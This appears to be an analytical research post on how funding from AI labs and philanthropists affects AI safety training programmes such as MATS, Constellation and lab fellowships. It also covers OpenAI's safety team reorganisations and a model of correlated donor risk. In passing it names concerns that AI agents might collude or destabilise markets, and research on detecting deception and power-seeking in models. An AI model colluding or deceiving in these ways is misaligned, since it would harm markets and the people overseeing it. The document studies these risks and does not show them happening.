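OpenAI's stated reason for paying outsiders, which a critic of the labs might also give, is that independent teams should explore "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas" that may not fit any one organisation's plans. The institute's choices look consistent with this. One grant went to LawZero, the nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it will deceive anyone or pursue its own agenda. Another grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are applying their work on how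 rules and incentives shape behaviour to the control of AI systems. A third pays Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, of Stanford, to test a training method whose results should be easier to predict. But the institute picked these three to show the range of its portfolio, so they may not be typical of the 60.

These grantees are mostly established academics. An award of £50,000 to £1 million can pay for students and junior staff, but neither OpenAI nor the institute says how many people the 60 projects will train. The institute also offers grantees cloud computing and API credits but does not say which backers supply them, so a grantee may use a lab's product as well as some of its money.

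When the institute announced the awards, it expected to open another round in summer 2026. It has since closed applications. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year but expects to make other academic grants.

### The call for multi-agent safety research

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), published on 11 June, announced a joint scheme offering up to $10 million for research on what happens when large numbers of AI agents built by different organisations interact. The concern is that agents which behave well in isolation might still collude or destabilise a market as a group. The company's partners are Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. They have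 not said how much each is giving.

The call covers four areas. Researchers can build realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces, or study how networks of agents fail and acquire new abilities. They can also test the systems agents use to establish identity and reputation, or develop ways to monitor agents already in use.

Google DeepMind is closer to the decisions here than OpenAI is in the Alignment Project. Schmidt Sciences manages the call, but its supporters will consider the applications, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. A Google DeepMind paper also inspired the call, along with a programme thesis from ARIA and a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation. The lab therefore helped to frame the questions and may help to choose which projects it funds, in both cases alongside other funders with their own research agendas.

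One selection criterion limits how useful the money can be to a company. Reviewers will ask whether a market, coordination or incentive failure makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. Google has an interest in agents that can trade safely, but a project its product teams would have done anyway should score badly on this test. It won't be clear how strictly the funders apply the test until they announce the winners, which they planned to do in autumn 2026.

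The terms suit universities better than people at the start of a career. Applicants can ask for up to $300,000, or for $300,000 to $1 million, over one or two years. $10 million would fund 33 projects at $300,000 each or 10 at $1 million. Independent researchers can apply, but to receive money they must first join an eligible nonprofit or find a fiscal sponsor, a charity that manages the award for them. A grant can pay doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and again the lead researcher chooses them.

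Award winners should find out which funder is paying, because each can attach its own conditions to the projects it supports. Schmidt Sciences usually pays one year at a time and does not guarantee the next, which makes it harder for a university to hire someone for two years. It will consider paying several years in advance where a university's rules require it. It does not normally seek ownership of what researchers produce. The Cooperative AI Foundation reproduces these terms in its own guidance, but most of them describe Schmidt Sciences' practice, and the guidance does not cover how Google DeepMind or Google.org would handle an award.

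### Adding up MATS's accounts

A reader can also trace a programme's income back to its sources. This is easy with MATS, which lists its donations by donor and date. The table groups the 2025 cash gifts listed in MATS's *Financial Transparency*.

| Donor | Cash given in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures | $20,011,710 | 95.8% |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $450,000 | 2.2% |
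| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $289,000 | 1.4% |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | $68,294 | 0.3% |
| Schwab Charitable | $50,000 | 0.2% |
| Tanmay Khattar | $12,000 | 0.1% |
| Manifund | $10,400 | less than 0.1% |
| Total | $20,891,404 | 100% |

The first row combines four payments. Two came from Coefficient through other charities, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and two came directly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. They belong together because Coefficient advises Good Ventures on its grants. A reader who went by the names on the payments might count three or four donors rather than one decision-maker.

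No lab appears in the table. Some of the money could still have come from lab employees, since Schwab Charitable and Manifund pass on gifts from people MATS does not name, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative also raises its money from others. But those three rows add up to $510,400, or 2.4% of the total. Even if all of that came from employees of Anthropic or OpenAI, MATS would still have depended on Coefficient for almost all its funding.

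No lab gave cash in 2024 either. MATS received about $6.2 million that year, of which Coefficient gave $4.0 million, or 65%. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative supplied another $1.5 million. It had managed MATS's finances until MATS became a separate charity, so some of that was probably earlier grant money, and Coefficient's share may have been nearer 90%. MATS received $20.9 million in 2025, but its spending did not necessarily triple, because donors often pay in advance and MATS was planning bigger cohorts and a third fellowship each year.

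The labs have given MATS their products. Anthropic gave API credits worth an estimated $35,000 in late 2024. Google gave $100,000 through an academic programme for its Gemini models in November 2025. OpenAI gave $120,000 worth of access to ChatGPT Pro and its coding agent, Codex, in March 2026. Thinking Machines, a younger AI company, gave a research grant of compute credits in November 2025, but MATS gives no dollar value for it.

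The three gifts with an estimated value total $255,000 over about a year and a half. Each fellow in the autumn 2026 cohort had $8,000 a month for compute, according to MATS, or about $18,500 over the ten weeks. If the labs' gifts could replace that spending dollar for dollar, they would cover about 14 fellows in a programme that was already taking 100 at a time. In practice they would cover fewer, because a fellow can't use a ChatGPT subscription to rent processors for studying an open-source model. The gifts may also have cost the labs less than their estimated value, since labs can usually provide their own products for less than the listed price.

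On these figures, MATS could lose every lab donation with little effect on its finances. Kidd says that the programme is "well-funded by Coefficient Giving", and he asks other donors to help it expand. MATS does depend on the labs in another way, which its accounts don't show because nobody bills MATS for it.

### Mentors on a lab's payroll

Many MATS mentors work for labs. The autumn 2026 cohort had mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as from nonprofits such as Redwood Research. Anthropic's mentors have their own stream, with a shared application. MATS's *Anthropic* page lists 11 of them, including the heads of several of the company's research teams.

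If each of the 11 mentors is paid $500,000 a year and gives half a day a week for 12 weeks, their time costs about $127,000 per cohort, slightly more than the largest gift in kind that MATS has recorded. Two cohorts would cost $254,000, almost exactly the value of all the labs' recorded gifts since 2024. The real figure could easily be double, since half a day a week is not much for someone with more than one fellow, and the estimate leaves out mentors from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But some mentors may do part of this work in the evenings, and that part would be their own gift rather than their employer's.

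The dollar figure understates how much MATS needs the labs. An extra $254,000 would replace almost everything they have given it since 2024 but would not be enough to hire 11 researchers from a frontier lab.

These mentors also shape the research. At the start of the programme, Anthropic holds a session where its staff pitch projects. Fellows have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. In the second week they receive a project, and whoever pitched it becomes their main mentor. MATS says fellows may also pitch their own ideas, but does not explain who would supervise those projects. The topics are close to the areas in which Anthropic recruits its own fellows, and include AI control (keeping a system from doing serious harm even if it is trying to), scalable oversight, model organisms and model welfare.

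The procedure resembles that of the Anthropic Fellows Program, and some of the people are the same. Samuel Marks and Jack Lindsey, who supervised the work on subliminal learning and circuit tracing, are mentors in the MATS stream. A MATS fellow can therefore work with Marks on an idea Marks proposed, on a stipend paid almost entirely by Coefficient. An Anthropic fellow can do much the same, paid by Anthropic. If a philanthropist funds the MATS placement to support research outside the labs' influence, the fellow's income is independent of the labs, but the choice of project is much less so.

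A programme's accounts therefore can't show how independent its research is. The philanthropist's money may still be well spent. An organisation that no lab controls provides the fellow's desk, housing and cohort, and MATS can send the next fellow to a mentor at Redwood Research instead. Fellows also gain from working with people who know how frontier models are built.

Lab money may enter again when the programme ends. MATS reports that fellows in the Anthropic stream frequently receive funding and further mentorship to finish their projects, but it does not say there who provides the funding. The arrangement stays the same if Coefficient pays, but if Anthropic does, an independent fellowship becomes a lab-funded placement partway through a paper. Readers could not tell this from the fellowship's title or the 2025 accounts.

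### Constellation's double role

Constellation is harder to classify than MATS. It describes itself as independent, but the team that supports its own Astra Fellowship also supports the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI fellowship.

Astra overlaps with the labs' own fellowships. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists 11 mentors for empirical research. According to a note, three of them (Joe Benton of Anthropic, and Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak of OpenAI) take part through their own organisations' fellowships, which those organisations run with Constellation. The other eight come from nonprofits, five of them from Redwood Research.

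Someone who applied to Astra hoping to work with Benton might, in effect, be applying to Anthropic. Benton also mentors in the Anthropic stream at MATS, so there are at least two ways to reach the same supervisor. Under MATS's autumn 2026 terms, the fellow would get $5,000 a month plus housing and meals, mostly funded by Coefficient. Under Anthropic's terms, the lab would pay the fellow about $16,700 a month. Astra's own stipend is $8,400 a month. An applicant should ask which programme would issue the offer, because the asterisk does not show who pays the stipend or whose publication rules apply.

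Philanthropic staff are mentors too, and on a larger scale. Astra lists 34 mentors for its strategy and governance stream, which covers policy and long-term planning. Thirteen work at Coefficient Giving and none at a frontier lab. Any concern about a donor's employees helping to decide what new researchers study applies here too. But fellows in this stream don't usually study Coefficient, whereas fellows who test AI models may well be studying their mentor's employer.

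People also move between these organisations. Kidd reports that former members of the MATS team went on to refound Astra and manage Anthropic's external partnerships in AI safety. Henry Sleight, now at Constellation, built MATS's London programme, worked closely with its mentors at Anthropic, and was an Astra fellow under Anthropic's Ethan Perez. Such moves are to be expected in a field this small, and they probably help the programmes run well. But they also mean that the people who would notice a lab's influence have often worked with the people who exert it.

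Constellation's income is much less visible than MATS's, and the best public evidence of it comes from tax filings. Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center* gives its 2023 revenue as $5.96 million. Of this, $4.34 million was a transfer from Redwood Research, which had run Constellation before it became a separate organisation. Another $1.06 million, or 18%, was payment for services, but the figures do not show who paid it. The payment can't have been for the Anthropic Fellows Program, which did not begin recruiting until December 2024, but it may have been for desk space. When Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $3 million for the Berkeley office in June 2023, people from roughly 20 organisations were working there, including some of the funder's own staff, according to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space*.

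Revenue rose to $12.6 million in 2024, according to Lucido Data's *CONSTELLATION RESEARCH CENTER INC*, which does not divide the total between gifts and fees. Most of it was probably philanthropic. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — General Support* records a further grant of $3.2 million, and Good Ventures' *Constellation — Programmatic Activities and Operating Expenses* records two more in June 2024, totalling $16.75 million. With the office grant, these come to $22.95 million, more than Constellation's combined revenue for 2023 and 2024. The two totals are not directly comparable because grants can cover several years, but they make a large contribution from the labs in that period unlikely.

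The more important period began in 2025, when Constellation started handling Anthropic's fellows in large numbers. The amounts Anthropic and OpenAI pay for this are not public, but they affect how a philanthropist should think about a grant to Constellation. The 2024 grants from Good Ventures were partly for fellowship programmes and partly for operating costs. If the labs pay less than the full cost of recruiting and housing their fellows, philanthropists are subsidising two of the richest AI companies. If they pay more, their fees help support Astra, an independent programme that would lose income if either lab moved its fellowship elsewhere.

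The revenue from services reported in Constellation's 2025 tax return should narrow this down. The tax authority received the 2023 return in mid-November 2024, and on the same timetable it would have received the 2025 return last month. If service revenue is still around $1 million, the labs are paying little for a programme that took dozens of fellows in its first year. A figure several times higher would suggest that lab fees have become a substantial part of the budget, though a funder would still have to ask Constellation which companies paid them.

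## Testing whether lab money makes training steadier

Whether fees from Anthropic and OpenAI make Constellation's finances safer depends on how reliably the labs pay and whether they would stop paying at the same time as its other donors. The size of a donor's gifts is a poor guide to either, since the FTX Future Fund was one of the field's largest donors in the year it collapsed.

### Five checks on a donor

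The length of the donor's commitment is the easiest thing to check, because a grant agreement normally states it. A programme can then compare that length with its own obligations. MATS closed applications for its autumn 2026 cohort on 7 June, and the cohort ran until 4 December, so a donor funding it had to commit for about six months. An office lease or a permanent member of staff needs a commitment of several years.

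How much notice a donor gives before withdrawing money matters most once a programme has made offers. If a donor to that cohort had given a month's notice in August, MATS would have had to find the money elsewhere or let down people who had already arranged to leave their jobs. With six months' notice, a programme can finish one cohort and shrink the next.

A donor's renewal record shows whether it keeps funding a program when no contract requires it to. The record is weak evidence unless it includes a year when the donor's finances were bad, since most donors renew when they are getting richer.

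The risk of losing funding also depends on which company budget it comes from. Money from a research team's budget may stop when the team closes, money from recruitment when the company stops hiring, and money from public relations when the publicity is no longer useful. A programme director planning three years ahead needs to know which budget the money comes from, though an applicant rarely does.

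The last check is whether the donor's bad years coincide with those of the programme's other donors. This is the hardest check to make from outside, and a programme can get it wrong even when each donor looks sound.

### Anthropic's record

The best evidence that lab money makes training steadier comes from Anthropic's fellowship. Anthropic had promised nothing beyond the pilot, but it started a second cohort in October 2025. Its next call for applications, which closed in January 2026, described several cohorts a year and offered places starting in May and July. By September, USC Viterbi was advertising places for January 2027. That makes at least four cohorts so far, with another planned, and each one since the pilot has been much easier to predict.

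The company can easily afford the fellowship. Its revenue has grown quickly, and investors valued it at $380 billion in February 2026. The roughly $20 million it has committed to fellows since early 2025 is about 0.005% of that valuation. A valuation is not cash, but a company of this size would have to be in very serious trouble before it needed to close the fellowship to save money.

Anthropic also benefits by recruiting from the fellowship, and has hired over 35% of past fellows. At that rate, and at about $127,000 per fellow on the 2026 terms, it spends roughly $360,000 on fellowships for each researcher it recruits. That money also pays for the research published by fellows it doesn't hire. A company with vacancies has a commercial reason to keep funding fellowships, while a philanthropist can lose interest in the field. But if Anthropic froze hiring, the fellowship would lose one of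 its main justifications just when former fellows most needed other employers.

Anthropic's two-year record is also too short to rule out a 30% chance of closing each year, because a programme with that risk would survive two years about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). All the programme's cohorts have come while the company was growing.

Anthropic has not publicly committed far ahead either. In January 2026, applicants could see that there would be fellows until about November, when the July cohort would finish. That is enough for an applicant, but an organisation deciding whether to rent another floor for Anthropic's fellows would need a longer promise in its contract with the company.

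### OpenAI's grants and its safety teams

OpenAI has given money to outside researchers in separate schemes and has repeatedly reorganised the teams that work on safety.

| Date | Money for outside researchers | Teams inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | | Announces the Superalignment team and pledges it a fifth of the company's compute over four years |
| 14 December 2023 | Announces the $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants | |
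| 18 February 2024 | Closes applications for the grants | |
| May 2024 | | Dissolves the Superalignment team |
| September 2024 | | Creates the Mission Alignment team |
| October 2024 | | Dissolves the AGI Readiness team |
| February 2026 | | News emerges that it has disbanded the Mission Alignment team |
| 6 April 2026 | Announces the Safety Fellowship | |
| Late July 2026 | Deadline for telling applicants the result | Splits up the Preparedness team, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies disbanding it |
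| 14 September 2026 | Fellowship begins | |

The closure of the Superalignment team had the closest connection to training money. The team worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI launched the Fast Grants "as part of our Superalignment project". The announcement listed the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, among its contributors. OpenAI planned to answer applicants by mid-March 2024. Sutskever and Leike both left in May, and on 17 May Fortune (2024) relayed a report that OpenAI had dissolved the team. A student who started a one-year fellowship that spring would have spent most of it after the team that offered it had closed.

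OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm so they would not be cut off from everyone else. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this explanation seriously but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Grantees may have kept the same contacts under a new manager, and there is no sign that OpenAI failed to pay an award. But the grantees lost a team that had its own reasons to ask for more money the following year.

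OpenAI offered the Fast Grants as a fixed sum with one deadline and promised no further rounds, so it kept its promise by paying out once and did not cancel them. A one-time scheme can't steady a training programme, but the announcement gave no reason to expect that it would.

The pledge of compute is a better test of OpenAI's reliability because it covered four years. OpenAI dissolved the team within the first year. It had pledged the team 20% of its compute, but the team received only 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation. If that is right, OpenAI fell far short of a public promise to its own staff, who were led by one of its co-founders. An outside programme would have less influence than that team and should want a lab's promise to it written into a contract.

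The two later closures are weaker evidence about training money. The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024 to do policy research outside the industry. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC DFW, OpenAI said it supported his decision and would reassign the rest of the team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company created the Mission Alignment team to promote its mission of making AI benefit everyone. A spokesperson quoted in dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world* called it a support unit that explained that mission to employees and the public. The Next Web describes the team as Superalignment's successor, but these accounts suggest a quite different role. It had about seven people,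 all of whom moved to other jobs in the company. Its closure probably ended little safety research, so counting it as another lost research team makes the pattern look worse than it was.

The most recent case is disputed. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that strong research leaders in each area all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both sides agree that different leaders are responsible for different risks.

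The timing was awkward for the new fellows. OpenAI had promised them an answer by 25 July, so some would have accepted places within days of the reported change, before they knew who would run the work they were joining. The fellowship covers severe misuse, which overlaps with the Preparedness team's subjects. But nobody appears to have lost a job, and a fellow whose mentor stayed may have noticed no difference.

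These changes came in just over two years, while OpenAI was growing, so lack of money doesn't explain them. Leaders resigned, and executives changed their minds about how to organise the work. A programme that relied on OpenAI would have to worry about such decisions even when the company was doing well. It would want its agreement to name a department or senior officer who must keep paying if the original team disappears.

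OpenAI kept funding outside research. It gave £5.6 million to the UK government's Alignment Project, and in December 2025 it invited proposals for $2 million of research on AI and mental health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). These schemes had different subjects and mostly different recipients. A junior researcher whose Superalignment fellowship ended in 2025 could not simply have renewed it through either one.

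### The timing of the 2026 fellowship

The New Yorker published its investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, a few hours before OpenAI announced the fellowship at 12:12 p.m. on 6 April. According to The Next Web's summary, the magazine reported that OpenAI had closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, stopped listing safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings, and removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Fortune (2026) had described the change to the mission statement in February, based on a filing that covered 2024.

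The reporters also asked to meet researchers working on existential safety, which means preventing disasters that could end humanity or permanently disempower it. An OpenAI representative asked what they meant and said existential safety was "not, like, a thing". According to Tech Brew, chief executive Sam Altman told them that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

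Farrow drew attention on social media to the timing of the fellowship. The obvious suspicion is that OpenAI announced it to distract from the investigation. The company had not publicly answered the investigation's specific claims when The Next Web reported on them.

OpenAI can't have designed the fellowship in response to the published article, because it already had an office for the fellows, an application form and dates running into the next year, none of which a company can arrange in a morning. But the reporters had contacted OpenAI before publishing, so its staff knew an article was coming and could have chosen the day of the announcement accordingly. The timing is therefore weak evidence about why the fellowship exists. If publicity was the main reason, the fellowship would be at risk once it stopped attracting any, whereas OpenAI has reason to continue it if it wants recruits or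 useful research.

A second cohort would be much better evidence. OpenAI calls the fellowship a pilot and makes no promise about later rounds. Anthropic also called its fellowship a pilot and was recruiting a second cohort about four months after the first fellows started, so the word should not put applicants off. On the same timetable, OpenAI would open applications in January 2027, shortly before its first fellows finish. If it has said nothing about a second cohort by that summer, a programme director should treat the fellowship as another one-off scheme.

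### Philanthropists who own lab shares

OpenAI's reorganisations did not make any philanthropist poorer, but a fall in the value of AI companies could. It might also lead the labs to cut their own programmes. A training programme funded by one philanthropist and one lab might then lose both funders.

Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the field's largest donors, have invested in frontier AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which rely on their money, therefore have some exposure to Anthropic.

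How much this matters depends on what else the donors own. Suppose a philanthropist gives away the same share of a fortune every year, and AI companies lose half their value. Giving falls by 10% if a fifth of the fortune is in those companies, and by 45% if nine-tenths of it is. Moskovitz is probably closer to the first case, since he made his fortune at Facebook. But Facebook's parent, Meta, is spending heavily on AI, so its shares might not protect his giving much in a general slump.

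Anthropic's founders are closer to the second case. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, most of which is presumably in the company. At the February 2026 valuation, each 1% of Anthropic that they own would provide about $3 billion for charity. That is three times what Manifund expected Coefficient to spend on AI safety in 2026. Not all of it will go to AI safety, because donors connected with Anthropic also care about global health and animal welfare. If the company's value halved before they sold, the $3 billion would fall to $1.5 billion.

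Employees have begun to sell their shares. In 2026 a $6 billion tender offer, in which investors offer to buy shares from staff, let them sell before the company went public. If, for illustration, sellers gave away a tenth of that amount, they would provide $600 million, about 1.5 times what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

Once a donor has sold their Anthropic shares and put the proceeds in a charitable fund, a later fall in the share price can't reduce that money unless the fund buys Anthropic shares itself. A pledge from someone who still holds the shares is much riskier, so a programme offered money by such a donor should ask whether they have already sold. Large foundations can keep grants level in a bad year by spending more of their capital, so their giving doesn't have to fall as fast as their wealth.

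The OpenAI Foundation has made the largest commitment but has said the least about when it will pay. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in December 2025 that the foundation had committed $25 billion, with no timetable, to health research and to what it calls AI resilience, meaning ways to reduce the risks of the technology. The two causes would share $2.5 billion a year if the money were spread over ten years, or $500 million a year if it were spread over fifty. The foundation's first $40.5 million went to more than 200 nonprofits, including dance companies and youth orchestras, and few of them specialised in technology. The foundation also depends on its stake in OpenAI. It may become an important supporter of AI safety training, but programme directors can't include any of the $25 billion in next year's budget.

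Some donors depend much less on the value of AI shares. The Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan foundations have begun to fund work on AI safety or governance, and governments pay from taxes. Their money has other weaknesses. The Alignment Project, for example, is unlikely to run again this year. But government budgets and Anthropic's share price are unlikely to fall for the same reason, so public money could protect a programme against a slump in AI even if it was less reliable in ordinary years.

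### The chance of losing two donors at once

A simple calculation shows how much shared risk matters for a hypothetical programme with two donors, each with a 10% chance of leaving in any given year. The 10% figure is illustrative, and nobody has measured the real chances.

If the donors' decisions are independent, the chance that both leave in the same year is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the same events affect both donors, the chance is higher. Statisticians describe the strength of this link with a correlation, written ρ. It is 0 when one donor's departure has no bearing on the other's, and 1 when the two always leave or stay together. With p as each donor's chance of leaving, the chance of losing both is

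p² + ρp(1 − p)

The p² term is the chance if the donors are independent, and the second term is the extra risk from the link between them. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

| In a given year | Independent donors (ρ = 0) | Some correlation (ρ = 0.25) | Strong correlation (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both donors stay | 81% | 83.25% | 85.5% |
| One leaves | 18% | 13.5% | 9% |
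| Both leave | 1% | 3.25% | 5.5% |

A programme with two strongly correlated donors has more years in which neither leaves than one with two independent donors, and it loses exactly one donor half as often. After a few good years, its director could easily conclude that the funding was unusually safe. But when one donor leaves, there is a 55% chance that the other leaves in the same year, compared with 10% for independent donors.

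The difference grows over time. Suppose that when only one donor leaves, the programme replaces it before the next year starts, and that one year's events don't affect the next. Over ten years, the chance of losing both donors in the same year is about 10% if their departures are independent and about 43% if ρ is 0.5.

Even so, a correlated second donor is better than none. A programme with a single donor has a 10% chance each year of losing all its funding. If a lab pays half the budget, that chance drops to 5.5%. An independent donor would reduce it about twice as much. This assumes that either donor alone could keep the programme running, and that the philanthropist doesn't leave because the lab has arrived.

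The benefit also depends on how reliable the lab is. Suppose the philanthropist still has a 10% chance of leaving, but the lab has a 30% chance. If their departures are independent, the programme has a 3% chance of losing both. If the correlation (ρ) is 0.5, that chance rises to 9.9%, almost the same as with the philanthropist alone. A correlation of 0.5 is extreme here, because it means the lab nearly always leaves when the philanthropist does. But it shows how a large donor can look valuable in the accounts and be almost no help in the year it is needed.

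OpenAI and Anthropic seem to present different risks. Judging by its history, OpenAI is fairly likely to end a scheme for internal reasons, but this would rarely coincide with a philanthropist's bad year. Anthropic's fellowship has been more dependable, but a slump that hurt the company would also shrink gifts from its founders and staff. A programme funded by both the Anthropic fellowship budget and Anthropic employees would therefore still carry much of the risk of relying on a single donor.

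### Whether philanthropists step back when labs pay

The calculation assumes that the philanthropist's decision to keep giving doesn't depend on whether the lab gives. But a foundation may see that Anthropic is training more than a hundred people a year and decide that its own money would do more good elsewhere. This could be sensible for the field, since the foundation might pay for policy work or for research that no lab wants to support, but it would leave a training programme no steadier than before.

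There is no direct evidence that lab money has led philanthropic funders to cut back. Funders that have explained their cuts gave other reasons, such as Open Philanthropy's wish for more distance from the Long-Term Future Fund. The closest evidence is that the fund, when it closed, said other grantmakers had moved into its area. This shows that a funder can consider others' giving when deciding whether to continue, but the fund's remark was not about labs.

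The totals show no sign that philanthropists are pulling back overall. Coefficient's gifts to MATS grew about fivefold in 2025, and Manifund expected Coefficient's AI safety spending to more than double in 2026, while Anthropic was building up its fellowship. But philanthropists might have spent even more on training if the labs had spent nothing, which nobody can observe. MATS is also a poor test because it received no cash from labs, so its donors had no lab grant to react to.

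The Alignment Project is slightly more informative, because the money from OpenAI, Microsoft and other later funders appears to have added to the original pool without replacing any of it. A government could still contribute less next time because companies had shown they would pay.

Lab schemes can also attract philanthropic money, as the Fast Grants and the AI Safety Fund did. The philanthropists who contributed have not said what they would have funded otherwise. If some of the money would have gone to an independent programme, the labs' schemes reduced that programme's income, even though no philanthropist gave less overall.

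A programme that refuses lab money has to ask philanthropists for its full cost, which leaves less for everyone else who depends on them. A refusal on grounds of independence can therefore make another organisation's funding less diverse. This effect was probably stronger in 2023, when a few million dollars was enough to rescue a major fund, than it is now.

Constellation would provide the best test of whether lab money displaces philanthropic grants. Good Ventures made its large 2024 grants before Anthropic had announced its fellowship, and the labs have since become regular customers. If the next philanthropic grants are smaller and the funder cites the labs' fees as a reason, the fees will have replaced grant money. If the grants stay the same size while the fees grow, the fees will be a second source of income that makes Constellation steadier, at least until the next fall in AI shares.

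## Testing whether lab money changes what is studied and said

A donor can fund researchers reliably for years and still narrow what they do. Lab money could change which questions fellows ask, which results they report, and how freely they criticise the company that pays them. Each of these effects could occur without the others. For example, a lab might choose a fellow's research question but let the fellow publish a result that embarrasses it. Fellows who choose their own questions might still keep quiet about the company's conduct.

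### How the influence would work

Labs influence which questions fellows study mainly by choosing which ones to offer. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects and OpenAI lists priority areas, so someone who wants to study something else will probably apply elsewhere, without the lab having to reject the idea.

The need for models narrows the choice further. API credits pay only for the donor's models, and some experiments need access that outsiders don't have. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the Montreal AI professor David Krueger describes a feeling among some researchers that their work is "less relevant if you don't have model access". That belief alone can be enough to send people to a lab, though access also varies inside companies and some employees report having little more than academics do.

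A sponsor can influence results at several stages. Medical Xpress (2017), covering research on drug trials, lists the framing of questions, the design and conduct of a study, the analysis, the choice of which results to report, and "spin" in the conclusions. A fellow's mentor normally helps with most of these. If a mentor asked for a rerun whenever Claude did surprisingly badly but accepted the first run when it did well, the paper could overstate Claude's performance even if every number in it were correct.

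Whether fellows criticise the lab that funds them depends partly on what they think they would lose by it. Suppose an Anthropic fellow believes that publishing a critical essay would cut their chance of a job there from 35%, roughly the rate for past fellows, to 25%, and that the job pays $150,000 a year more than their next best option. The essay would cost them $15,000 in expected first-year pay, or about four weeks' stipend. That could deter them even if Anthropic never threatened anyone and they were wrong about the risk.

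Fellows can feel the same pressure even when no lab pays them, because they may still hope to work at one. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that most scholars in that extension of the MATS programme hoped to join a frontier lab, though it found no clear case of anyone with that plan succeeding.

### What independent programmes offer

The obvious way to check whether lab money changes what is studied is to count projects by theme. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, which Garg posted on 2 December 2026, counts them for four independent programmes: MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg had spent months reading project descriptions as an applicant, and came to see each project as a bet on where the field should train its next researchers. He collected the projects and mentor streams from public lists and tagged each with its research themes.

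A count like this measures what mentors offer, but it can't show what fellows would have liked to do or which projects they finished. Unless the entries are weighted by the number of places, a stream that takes six fellows also counts the same as a project that takes one.

Such a count is hard to compare with the labs' priorities because Anthropic and OpenAI publish the areas they want fellows to work on but not the number of places in each. A reader can compare which subjects appear, but if a tenth of independent projects concerned scalable oversight, nobody outside Anthropic could say whether its own share was higher.

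The independent programmes' lists also include lab employees. Arthur Conmy, a MATS mentor and former MATS fellow, worked at Google DeepMind and is now at Anthropic. On MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page, he proposes work on interpreting reasoning models, provoking strange behaviour from models "in the wild", and model organisms. A count of independent projects would include his stream, so some of the overlap between independent programmes and labs comes from the same people appearing in both. Grouping the projects by the mentor's employer would make the comparison much more useful.

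Even that would miss the influence of published research. SPAR, which matches mentees with research mentors, listed 137 projects for spring 2026. In one, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley planned to detect the internal signs of deception and power-seeking described in Anthropic's research, and to stop an agent before it acted on them. Nothing in the listing suggests that Anthropic paid for this. Anthropic had published an interesting result and other scientists wanted to build on it, as they are supposed to. SPAR also listed a project on what governments could learn from other kinds of regulation about screening orders for synthetic genetic material, which is far from the labs' main interests.

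### Following interpretability

Interpretability is a better test than a single count, because many independent programmes took it up and two labs have since changed their approach to it. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, interpretability was so dominant in that winter's cohort that MATS planned to reduce its share and support mentors in AI governance. By summer 2024, MATS had at least four governance mentors.

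People disagree about why interpretability became so popular. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called the surge "misguided" in a remark quoted in Transformer, and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. In a 2024 paper, the researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described a less deliberate process, in which students needed advisers and funders needed people to fund. Both accounts could be true even if no lab paid any of the students. The subject may also have attracted people because it was interesting, and because a newcomer could do useful work on a small model without much compute.

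In December 2025, Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to practical problems on which it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, away from a complete account of how neural networks work and towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Jack Lindsey mentors both Anthropic fellows and MATS fellows, so a change in his priorities can affect both fellows whose stipends come from a lab and fellows whose stipends come from Coefficient.

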